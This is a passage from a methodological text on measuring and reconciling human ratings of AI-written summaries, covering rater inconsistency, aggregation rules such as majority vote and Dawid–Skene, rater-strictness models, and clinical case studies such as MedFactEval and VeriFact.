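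If each person rates each item only once, nobody can tell a considered view (v) from a slip (e). If the same person rates the item again, v stays the same and e changes. In this model, the average squared difference between one person's two ratings of an item estimates 2σ²<sub>e</sub>. Between two people, it estimates 2(σ²<sub>e</sub> + σ²<sub>v</sub> + σ²<sub>r</sub>). If the first were 0.5 and the second 2.0, a quarter of the disagreement between people would come from their own inconsistency. Evaluators who can see or remember their first ratings will look more consistent than they are, so those ratings need to be hidden and enough time has to pass for evaluators to forget them.

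In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to recheck their reasons as well as their labels. Four annotators decided whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged all 1,933 explanations for the 500 items, including their own, without seeing who had written which. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%) were errors.

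Some of these were obvious slips. In one item, the first text says that people made little effort to convert the local inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator marked the second as following from the first and explained the choice by referring to a speaker who "does not understand". The explanation seems to belong to another item, and all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected it.

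Another case is less clear. One text says that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the other says they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the explanation, but two colleagues found the explanation sensible. The annotators reread their own reasons alongside everyone else's, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague's argument persuaded them rather than because they had made a mistake.

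Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the team kept only labels whose explanations were still accepted by the annotators who wrote them, and to 0.69 when it kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The last figure is high partly because removing labels that other annotators reject removes disagreement. Even then, items had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels, so not all the variation was error.

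Chew and colleagues reanalyzed these data and concluded that stable differences between people describe the disagreement better than a single shared truth does. They broke down the variation in whether a judge accepted an explanation:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of judge and writer | 0.23 |
| The writer of the explanation | 0.02 |

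These figures support a narrower conclusion, because the largest component is how readily each judge accepted explanations in general, which looks more like strictness than a different interpretation. If some people shared a way of reading that others did not, the variance for particular pairs should be large, but it is only about a quarter of the variance for items. With four judges, these estimates are all rough. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, so even a large pair effect would not prove that both readings are legitimate.

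The annotators also differed in how often they rejected their own labels. According to the model, a typical annotator did so about 7% of the time, and one a standard deviation above average about 21%. The rate barely varied from item to item. A high rate could mean carelessness in the first round or unusual honesty in the second, so it isn't enough reason on its own to dismiss an annotator.

### Revising definitions and training evaluators

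If the rubric is the problem, the team has to rewrite it and check whether people now apply it consistently. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* describes how a panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, did this for clinical summaries by adapting an older tool for notes written by physicians. In the first round, they dropped two criteria that overlapped with others and added one for stigmatizing language and one for citations to the source notes. In the second, they refined the definitions and wrote scoring instructions. In the third, three senior physicians tried out the revised rubric, and the panel kept revising it until all three agreed on the wording.

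Three senior physicians then scored three example cases, which the evaluators studied in a live training session. The evaluators practiced for some days, raising questions and disagreements, and independently rated three more cases before starting the full set.

The resulting instrument, PDSQI-9, had an overall ICC of 0.867 but an alpha of only 0.575. As with the Ghent figures, the gap nearly disappears if one converts each ICC from an average of evaluators (here the five in the study's reliability analysis) to a single evaluator:

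| Criterion | Published ICC | ICC for one evaluator (calculated here) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |
| Overall | 0.867 | 0.57 | 0.575 |

This form of ICC excludes differences in strictness, while alpha includes them, so the similar values suggest that the evaluators were about equally strict. The training may have helped, but the study has no ratings from before the training or from untrained physicians to compare against. The team had instructed some models to make mistakes so that the summaries would vary widely in quality. Such variation tends to raise both coefficients, so agreement on ordinary summaries could be lower. A single physician's rating of accuracy was still not very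 reliable after three rounds of revision and the training.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about whether the notes offered anything to synthesize. The "synthesized" criterion measures whether a summary reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and not just a collection of facts from the notes. The team added a preliminary question about whether the notes gave any opportunity for this, and the evaluators were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Evaluators who disagree about the opportunity will naturally disagree about how well the summary used it. The team didn't remove the disagreement by adding the question, but they learned where they needed a further definition.

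Evaluators' scores for thoroughness also differed more when the notes were longer, with a correlation of 0.26. Evaluators may have missed evidence in the longer notes, or they may have disagreed about which findings mattered, since longer notes contain more findings.

### Whether a second round improves the ratings

Evaluators usually agree more after a second round of rating. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts rated news summaries and then reconsidered divergent ratings in a second round, which raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters scored summaries of customer reviews twice, and average alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.86 for faithfulness and from 0.34 to 0.76 for specificity, which had the lowest initial agreement. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*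 (2025) reports that agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and attributes the improvement in relevance to fuller guidelines on what counts as important.

These increases are weaker evidence than they look, because re-rating only the divergent items raises agreement even if the evaluators learn nothing. Suppose two evaluators choose scores from 1 to 5 at random, so alpha is expected to be 0. On average, they will differ by three or more points on 24% of items. If they re-rate only those items, again at random, alpha rises to about 0.36 (treating the steps of the scale as equal). Real evaluators who can see each other's scores may also move closer just to end the dispute.

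The group with higher agreement can also be the less accurate one. In *SummEval*, crowd workers agreed with each other more (0.49) than the experts did in their first round. But in one of the study's examples, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, the crowd workers gave three summaries similar scores for consistency with the article (3.8, 3.4 and 3.2), whereas the experts gave them 5.0, 2.0 and 5.0. The third summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera", yet the crowd workers gave it 2.8 for fluency, compared with the experts' 1.7.

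A team can guard against an artificial increase in agreement by mixing an unmarked random sample of undisputed items into the second round. If evaluators change many of those ratings too, the first round was unreliable, and some of its apparent agreement was luck. Reviewing the sample may also uncover errors that nobody disputed the first time. The team should test a new rule on summaries the evaluators have never discussed, because they may remember what the group decided about the old ones.

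## Combining ratings by vote, average or statistical model

Many teams collect independent ratings and combine them by a fixed rule, without asking the evaluators to discuss them. This costs less than a meeting and stops a confident evaluator from swaying the others. The choice of rule can decide the result. For factuality, the pharmacist gave the warfarin summary 1, the hospital physician 4 and the nurse 3. If a score of 3 is enough to pass, the summary passes by majority vote and by the median, which is 3, but fails by the mean, which is 2.7. It also fails if one score below 3 is enough to reject it.

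### What each rule assumes

Majority voting assumes that an item has one right label. The classic argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the panel grows. For a criterion such as appropriateness, which may have no single right answer, a vote only shows which view is more common on the panel.

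Taking the mean treats the steps of the scale as equal and relies on rating errors in opposite directions cancelling out. The median uses only the order of the ratings, so one extreme score hardly affects it. This helps if the extreme score is a mistake, but hurts if it came from the only rater who noticed an error in the summary.

Some teams fail an item if anyone flags it. This rule also assumes there is a right answer, and it works well only if most flags are correct. But it doesn't require most evaluators to notice each error. Other rules fall between this one and a majority vote. Stenzl and colleagues required four of five model judges to accept a fact, so two objections were enough to fail it. Teams can also combine methods. The developers of VeriFact, which checks clinical text against patient records, took a vote before using adjudication.

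### When a majority catches fewer errors than one person

Suppose three evaluators check 100 summary sentences, five of which contain an error. Each evaluator catches a given error with probability *c* = 0.4 and wrongly flags a sound sentence with probability 0.05, independently of the others. At least two of the three catch an error with probability

3c²(1 − c) + c³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352

and at least one catches it with probability

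1 − (1 − c)³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

The same formulas give the false alarms, with 0.05 in place of *c*.

| Rule | Errors caught if c = 0.4 | Errors caught if c = 0.7 | False alarms among the 95 sound sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 40% | 70% | 4.8 |
| Majority of three | 35% | 78% | 0.7 |
| Anyone flags | 78% | 97% | 13.5 |

When each evaluator has a catch rate of 0.4, a majority vote misses more errors than one evaluator alone. Adding evaluators makes this worse, since a majority vote among seven would catch only 29%. Voting helps when each evaluator catches more than half of the errors, as in the column for 0.7.

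The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. At a catch rate of 0.4, one evaluator labels 92% of the sentences correctly and the majority vote labels 96% correctly, because voting removes most of the false alarms. But accepting all 100 sentences without reading them would score 95%, since only five contain errors. Condorcet's condition holds for these evaluators on average, but it fails on those five sentences, which matter most.

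The "anyone flags" rule catches about two more of the five errors than the majority does, but it also raises about 13 more false alarms. It is the better rule if missing an error is more than six times as bad as rechecking a sound sentence. False alarms increase with the size of the panel, however, and ten such evaluators would together flag 40% of the sound sentences.

Real catch rates can be low. In *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), annotators marked factual errors in 300 news summaries. On average, only slightly more than one annotator marked each error, compared with about 1.5 in the example above, where the catch rate is 0.4. The annotators then reconciled their marks and agreed on 65 errors, many of which a majority vote would probably have discarded. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) similarly found that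 when two crowd workers agreed on the type of an error, a third who disagreed often saw no error.

False alarms can be common too. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions. Experts checked a sample and found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. A team that counts an error whenever anyone flags one in such data needs a second check for false alarms. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) included such a check when it merged the errors found by three separate procedures. The merging lowered the share of story summaries labeled faithful from 63.5% to 37.5%.

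### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumed that evaluators miss errors independently. Suppose instead that each evaluator catches half of the errors with probability 0.8 and that nobody notices the other half. Each person still catches 40% overall, but "anyone flags" now catches 50% instead of 78%, and adding evaluators cannot raise it above 50%. The majority catches 45%, more than before, because evaluators now tend to catch the same errors.

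The loss is smaller with better evaluators. If one error in five is invisible to every evaluator and each catches 70% of all errors, the share caught under "anyone flags" falls from 97% to 80%, while the share caught by majority vote hardly changes, from 78% to 77%. In both cases, the rule that gains most from independent evaluators also loses most when they all miss the same errors.

The loss of independence can also be expressed as a number of votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of an average of *k* votes, each correct with probability *p* and correlated with the others at ρ:

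variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

An average of *n* independent votes has variance p(1 − p) / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judged whether one short text followed from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies helped little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten other judges were worth 3.5 independent votes.

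Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kind of task. That is better than the models, but the estimate is probably too high, because the simulated panels drew their labels from the same 100 annotators whose majority choice was taken as the right answer. A mistake that most annotators made therefore counted as correct.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

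A vote gives a careless evaluator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They developed the method to combine patient histories taken by several doctors.

In the model, every item has one true category and every evaluator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label to items of each true category. θ<sub>jkl</sub> is the probability that evaluator *j* gives label *l* to an item whose true category is *k*, and π<sub>k</sub> is the prevalence of category *k*. With only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", each matrix is fully described by a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

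A team could count each evaluator's mistakes if it knew the true categories, and could work out the most probable categories if it knew the evaluators' error rates. The algorithm starts with a guess at each item's category probabilities, such as the share of evaluators who chose each label, and alternates between two steps until the estimates stabilize. Let q<sub>ik</sub> be the current probability that item *i* belongs to category *k*.

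1. Estimate the evaluators. π<sub>k</sub> is the average of q<sub>ik</sub> over all items. θ<sub>jkl</sub> is the sum of q<sub>ik</sub> over the items to which *j* gave label *l*, divided by the sum over all the items *j* rated.
2. Estimate the items. q<sub>ik</sub> is proportional to π<sub>k</sub> multiplied by the probability, for each evaluator, of the label that person actually gave. The results are then scaled so that they add up to 1.

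In an invented example, a pharmacist, a physician and a nurse each label the same ten sentences as supported or unsupported. The starting probability that a sentence is unsupported is the share of the three who labeled it unsupported.

| Who flagged the sentence | Number of sentences | Starting probability of an error | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Physician and nurse | 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
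| Pharmacist only | 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Nobody | 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The starting probabilities add up to 4 expected errors, so the estimated prevalence of errors is 0.4. The sentences the physician flagged account for 3.33 of the 4, which gives the physician a catch rate of 0.83. The physician's false-alarm rate is 0.11. The nurse gave the same labels and so has the same rates. The pharmacist has a catch rate of 0.67 and a false-alarm rate of 0.22.

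For a sentence that only the pharmacist flagged, the second step compares two products:

unsupported: 0.4 × 0.67 × 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0074

supported: 0.6 × 0.22 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.105

The probability of an error is 0.0074 / (0.0074 + 0.105), or about 0.07. In the next round, the physician's and nurse's catch rates rise to 0.96. The pharmacist's catch rate falls to 0.52, with a false-alarm rate of 0.32.

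If the pharmacist is careless, these estimates improve on equal votes. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the weights overturn a majority. Two mediocre annotators choose category 1, which is rare, and a better one chooses category 2. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. A label from someone who answers without regard to the item has no effect, but a biased annotator's labels can still be informative because the model allows for the bias.

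### When most evaluators share a misreading

Suppose the two sentences that only the pharmacist flagged report open questions as decisions, like "warfarin will be restarted", and the two that only the physician and the nurse flagged also contain real errors. Each person then caught four of the six errors and raised no false alarms, so all three were equally good. Yet the algorithm rates the physician and the nurse as nearly perfect and the pharmacist as little better than chance, and it accepts both sentences that only the pharmacist flagged. The "anyone flags" rule would have caught all six errors.

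The cause is the multiplication in the second step, which is valid only if evaluators' mistakes are independent once the true category is known. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the model's key assumption. When two people share a misreading, the algorithm counts it as two independent pieces of evidence. The ten rows of labels would be the same if the pharmacist really were careless, so analyzing them further could not distinguish the two cases.

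The model also can't detect from the labels alone that most of the panel is wrong, because the labels would fit equally well if everyone consistently called supported sentences unsupported and vice versa. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, in the documentation for the statistical software Stan, therefore recommends starting assumptions that favor evaluators who are better than chance. A team can do more by mixing in sentences whose labels it has verified independently and fixing the probability that each is supported at 0 or 1. To expose the shared misreading here, some of those sentences would have to report an open question as a decision.

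Whether Dawid–Skene beats a majority vote depends on the data. In Kohli's tests with nine model judges, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for majority vote, but it was ahead in another, with 89.5% to 88.7%. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that voting can be much better when half the evaluators are experts on one type of item and half on another. Dawid–Skene gives each person a single confusion matrix for all items, so it can't represent a pharmacist who is excellent on drugs and average on everything else.

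Some later models add a difficulty for each item. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also allow for how easy an item is to guess and how well it separates good raters from poor ones. In GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, an annotator with ability α labels an item of ease β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−αβ</sup>)

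On a very hard item, β is near 0 and evaluators are effectively guessing, so the model predicts that their ratings will be split. If all the evaluators make the same mistake, the model treats the item as easy and their answer as correct.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient evaluators

On a five-point scale, evaluators can differ in strictness even when they notice the same things. This distorts a comparison if one system's summaries happen to go to stricter people. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates strictness along with quality. In the form that Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use for summaries, the odds of a score of *c* + 1 rather than *c* are given by

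log(P<sub>c+1</sub> / P<sub>c</sub>) = θ<sub>i</sub> − ρ<sub>r</sub> − δ<sub>d</sub> − τ<sub>c</sub>

where θ is the quality of summary *i*, ρ is the strictness of rater *r*, δ is how hard it is to score well on criterion *d*, and τ is the difficulty of that step on the scale. Suppose the right-hand side is 1 for a rater of average strictness. Between those two scores, that rater chooses the higher one 73% of the time. A rater who is stricter by one unit chooses it 50% of the time.

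A statistical model can separate summary quality from rater strictness only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one group rates only system X and another rates only system Y, low scores for X could come from bad summaries or strict raters, and there is no way to calculate which from the scores.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a version of the model to ratings that OpenAI collected in 2020. Fifteen people had scored news summaries from 19 sources on a seven-point scale. T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries, had the highest average score of the models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback outranked both T5 and the summaries written by people. The raters who scored one of these two models were strict and favored the middle of the scale.

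This shows that an adjustment can change a ranking, but it is weak evidence that the new ranking is better. The researchers fitted a separate model to each source because a joint model did not work with their data. Each model has its own zero point, and the paper does not describe putting the 19 sets of estimates on one scale. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

Generalizability theory, an older method from the same field, extends the variance breakdown behind the intraclass correlation to several sources of error, such as evaluators and occasions. It helps a team plan which evaluators should rate which summaries. Suppose the variance is 1.0 between summaries, 0.5 from differences in evaluators' strictness and 1.5 from everything else, and each summary gets three ratings. If the same three people rate every summary, their strictness doesn't affect the ranking, and the ranking's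 reliability is 1 / (1 + 1.5/3), or 0.67. If a different three people rate each summary, strictness adds to the error and reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 2.0/3), or 0.60.

Much disagreement remains after an adjustment for strictness. Cong and colleagues fitted their model to eight people's ratings of the 1,600 news summaries in *SummEval*, and the actual scores still differed from the predicted ones by about 0.9 points (root mean square) on a five-point scale. Some of this error arises because the model gives each summary one quality value for all four criteria, so it cannot describe a summary that is well written but inaccurate. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that, in the Rasch tradition, researchers should treat a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept, and not simply change the model until it fits.

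The usual models also assume that a rater is equally strict about everything, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes may be unrealistic. If the pharmacist is strict only about overstated certainty, raising all of that person's scores by the same amount would be a mistake. Because these methods measure each rater's strictness relative to the other raters, they can't correct for leniency that the whole panel shares.

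### Seven physicians and ten models

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) compares a vote by language models with a vote by physicians, which serves as the standard. For each of 30 patients at Stanford, senior physicians chose three key facts that a discharge summary must not omit, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Two AI systems, one built on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-R1, each summarized all 30 cases. Seven physicians independently judged whether each summary contained each fact, and the majority judgment became the reference label. A jury of ten language models voted on the same question.

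"Does the summary include this fact?" is more likely to have one right answer than "Is this summary good?" But disagreement about what matters still affects the choice of key facts, which a single physician could make alone.

For the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92), compared with an average of 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83) for a single physician. The difference was 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.29). For the DeepSeek summaries, it was only 0.02. The team designed the study to test whether the jury was at most 0.10 worse than one physician, and the results support that but don't establish that the jury was better.

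Each physician belonged to the panel, which could have inflated their agreement with it, so Grolleau and colleagues compared each one with the majority of the other six. But they compared the jury with the majority of all seven, so the two kappas use different reference labels. Six physicians can also split three to three, and the paper gives no rule for such ties.

A simple calculation suggests that this matters little. Suppose half the facts are present, each physician is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, and a coin flip settles ties. A physician's expected kappa is then 0.66 against the other six, 0.68 against seven different physicians, and 0.70 against a panel that includes the physician's own vote. On these assumptions, the team's method put the single physician at a disadvantage of about 0.02, far less than the 0.15 gap for the GPT-4o summaries.

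The jury's larger advantage comes from combining ten votes, while the physician has one. Under the same assumptions, a second panel of seven physicians would have a kappa of 0.95 with the first. The result therefore supports using the jury in place of one physician, but not a panel.

The physicians voted only on whether facts were present. The jury also found contradictions, at rates of 10% to 25% depending on the system, but the team reviewed these manually, without a physicians' vote. Whether a fact is present and whether it is contradicted can be hard to separate. If the key fact were the clinic's decision on 14 March, "warfarin will be restarted on 14 March" would have the right drug and date, and some physicians might mark the fact as present even though the sentence misstates it.

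## Settling disagreements by adjudication or discussion

Someone has to check the note to find out whether a pharmacist who rejects "warfarin will be restarted" is right, because votes and statistical models use only the ratings. In adjudication, one or more additional people check the note and decide. In discussion, the original evaluators explain their reasons to each other and try to agree. Some teams combine the two methods and use them only for the cases that a vote doesn't settle.

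### A senior third reader

In the simplest arrangement, two evaluators rate every summary independently, and a more experienced colleague decides wherever they differ. The benefit depends on what the colleague sees. If the label is yes/no and the colleague sees only the source and the summary, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. The team saves reading time, but it gains accuracy over a majority vote only if the colleague is a better evaluator than the other two.

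Seeing the evaluators' reasons can make a large difference. Suppose two evaluators each catch 40% of errors, independently, and each wrongly flag 5% of sound sentences, as in the earlier example of voting. Both catch 16% of the errors, and exactly one of them catches another 48%. A third reader of the same quality who works from the texts alone brings the total to 35%. A third reader who also sees the objection and the passage behind it might settle nine disputes in ten correctly. The share of errors caught would then be

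0.16 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.59

with only about one false alarm among 95 sound sentences. But 36% of the errors never reach the third reader, because neither evaluator noticed them.

The weakness of this arrangement is that one person's habits decide the disputed ratings. If the senior reader thinks "will be restarted" is only slightly firm wording, every disputed sentence of that kind will pass, and this leniency will not show up in any agreement figure. If the senior reader also knows who gave each rating, a nurse's objection may count for less than a physician's, even when the nurse has found the right passage.

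### New independent readers

A team can instead give the disputed summary to people who have never seen it, without telling them about the dispute. Nobody can defer to anyone else, so the new ratings are as independent as the old ones. But the new readers don't learn what the objector found. They have to find it again, perhaps in a long record, and disputed items tend to be hard, so they may well divide as the first group did. Some of their agreement will also be due to chance, since two people who choose at random among three labels match a third of the time.

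### Discussion to consensus

In a consensus meeting, evaluators explain their ratings and point to the evidence, and the group talks until everyone agrees or it gives up. Evaluators can answer objections immediately. For example, the pharmacist could show the physician and the nurse the remark in the note that the clinic will decide on 14 March, which might quickly settle the factuality dispute. No passage in the note can settle the dispute over appropriateness, because the pharmacist and the physician differ over how much risk to accept. The physician might win that argument through seniority or persistence.

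Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, saw this kind of influence when they recorded three sleep technologists, who label recordings of patients' brain activity during sleep. In their meeting, the group sometimes favored its most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. Perceived experience and skill in arguing also seemed to matter in a later video call. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* raises the same concern about expert panels, mentioning bias from vocal leaders and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view.

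Fatigue also encourages evaluators to give way, because doing so ends the meeting. Evaluators who know that every disagreement means more work also have a reason to avoid disagreeing. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, guarded against this by giving people with few disputes extra items to label, so that agreeing would not reduce their work. If the team records only the final label, it loses the minority's reason, which may have been the only evidence of an error.

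### Written exchanges and Delphi rounds

Evaluators can also exchange their reasons in writing, often under pseudonyms. After their pilot meetings, the sleep researchers built a website for this. One expert at a time went through the disputed segments of a recording, saw the others' current labels and written reasons, and chose a label again. For each choice, the expert had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the scoring guidelines and state how far the recording met the rule's conditions. The experts didn't know who their colleagues were or how long they had worked.

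Written discussion is slower than talking, and its effect depends on whether people can reply. In a one-round exchange, an evaluator reads a counterargument and then keeps or changes the label. *Cicero* (2018) argues that some misconceptions become apparent only after several turns. With multi-turn written discussion, crowd workers' accuracy on a difficult word-association task rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. However, the task had a right answer and the workers had training in how to argue, so the result is weak evidence about discussion of criteria such as appropriateness.

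The Delphi method is an older, more controlled form of written exchange in which participants never communicate directly. As Schaekermann and colleagues describe it, experts answer a questionnaire and justify their answers. A facilitator summarizes the answers, leaves out justifications that seem irrelevant, and sends the summary to the experts, who reconsider their answers. This repeats until the experts are unanimous or have completed a fixed number of rounds.

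Anonymity removes the influence of rank but not the pressure to conform, since each expert can still see where the majority stands. Much also depends on what the facilitator passes on. If the summary of the warfarin ratings reads "median 3, range 1 to 4" and leaves out the pharmacist's quotation from the note, the pharmacist learns only that everyone else scored higher, and the others don't see the evidence behind the low score. In their own experiment, Schaekermann and colleagues kept Delphi's anonymity but passed on every reason unfiltered.

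### How VeriFact's clinicians reached a label

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, settled disagreements by a vote, then new readers, then discussion. The VeriFact system splits a text about a patient into statements, retrieves related facts from the patient's electronic health record, and uses a language model to check whether those facts support each statement.

To test the system, the team needed human labels. They selected 100 patients from an American hospital and used two accounts of each patient's stay, one by a physician and one by the model Llama 3.1. They split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), matches the article published in *NEJM AI* and contains 13,070 statements. The preprint had 13,290, and the counts and agreement figures below come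 from the preprint.

Each of 25 clinicians received 12 patients at random and labeled every statement about them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" covered statements that the patient's record contradicted or only partly supported, and "Not Addressed" covered those it didn't mention. The clinicians could search the record, but they saw each statement separately, without the text it came from, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. Three clinicians labeled each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 65 hours per clinician and nearly two and a half minutes per label.

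The team then settled each statement as follows:

1. If at least two of the three clinicians agreed, their label became final.
2. If all three chose different labels, which happened for 478 statements, two further physicians labeled the statement independently. If they agreed, their label became final.
3. If they disagreed, they discussed the statement with a third physician until they reached consensus.

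### What the agreement table shows

| Statements | Claims, model-written | Sentences, model-written | Claims, physician-written | Sentences, physician-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| At least one clinician chose "Supported" | 88.7% | 84.9% | 75.5% | 65.8% |
| At least one chose "Not Supported" | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| At least one chose "Not Addressed" | 31.1% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

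The clinicians agreed less about the physicians' accounts, probably in part because the physicians knew things from bedside conversations and other wards' notes, which the dataset lacks. They also agreed less about whole sentences than about claims. A sentence can contain both a supported and an unsupported claim, but the clinicians had to give it a single label.

Each percentage is the agreement rate averaged over the three pairs of clinicians. A statement scores 100% if all three clinicians agree, 33% if they split two to one, and 0% if all three differ. The figures near 33% in the "Not Supported" row are about what would result if every one of those statements had split two to one.

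Part of the drop from 88.5% to 34.0% occurs because the row excludes every claim that all three clinicians accepted. Three people who each rejected a random 5% of claims would also score about 33% on the claims that at least one of them rejected. Readers also can't tell from the row who was outvoted, because two rejections and one acceptance score the same as one rejection and two acceptances.

But the row does limit how often all three clinicians rejected the same statement. If *A* is the average agreement in the row and *t* is the share of three-way splits, the unanimous share is

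u = (3A − 1 + t) / 2

A three-way split always includes one "Not Supported", so all 478 splits are among the 3,402 statements that the row covers, and *t* is about 0.14. With *A* between 0.314 and 0.340, the three clinicians were unanimous on roughly 4% to 8% of those statements. When one clinician marked a statement "Not Supported", the other two rarely both chose the same label.

About 2,700 of these statements must also have split two to one. The vote settled them without anyone looking at the record again, because the team reviewed only statements where the vote had no winner. In some of these splits, the outvoted clinician may have found a real error. In the earlier example, where three evaluators each catch 40% of errors, a majority vote catches 35%. If a reviewer had examined every split and decided nine in ten correctly, the process would have caught 71%, and the reviewer would have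 read about 17 of the 100 sentences.

Chung and colleagues wanted labels that approximate the judgment of the average clinician, and a majority vote serves that purpose. But such a label is stronger evidence of what clinicians usually conclude from a record than of what the record supports, particularly where only one of the three clinicians found the relevant passage.

### Whether VeriFact exceeds clinicians

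The preprint reports that VeriFact agreed with the reconciled labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. It suggests that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. The published version gives a higher figure for VeriFact, 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

This comparison has two problems. The preprint's 92.7% is for sentences, while the 88.5% is for atomic claims. The team also compared VeriFact with a reconciled label but compared clinicians with one another. Two clinicians can disagree because either of them made a mistake, whereas a majority label contains fewer individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with.

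A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two labels and each clinician is right with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For this to be 88.5%, *a* must be about 0.94. A majority of three such clinicians is right 98.9% of the time, and a fourth clinician of the same quality would agree with that majority on 92.9% of claims. The 92.9% is an upper limit, reached if all claims are equally hard. If the clinicians disagreed only on claims where each was equally likely to choose either label, voting would remove no mistakes and the fourth clinician would match the majority only 88.5% of the time.

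| Model-written text | Two clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the reconciled label | A further clinician with the majority label (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.5% to 92.9% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 84.7% to 90.0% |

VeriFact roughly matched a single clinician on claims or trailed by up to four points, and it led by three to eight points on sentences. These estimates do not account for the third label. VeriFact's figures are also slightly inflated because the team tried many settings and reported the one that agreed best with these same labels. A direct comparison would score each clinician against their colleagues' majority label for the same statements, much as Grolleau and colleagues did with their seven physicians.

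High overall agreement also depends mostly on supported statements, which make up most of the model-written text. One of the best settings never labeled a sentence from that text "Not Addressed", so it would have missed any statement that belonged in that category. For a hospital that wants to catch errors, the share of unsupported statements the system flags matters more than overall agreement.

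### Experiments on discussion

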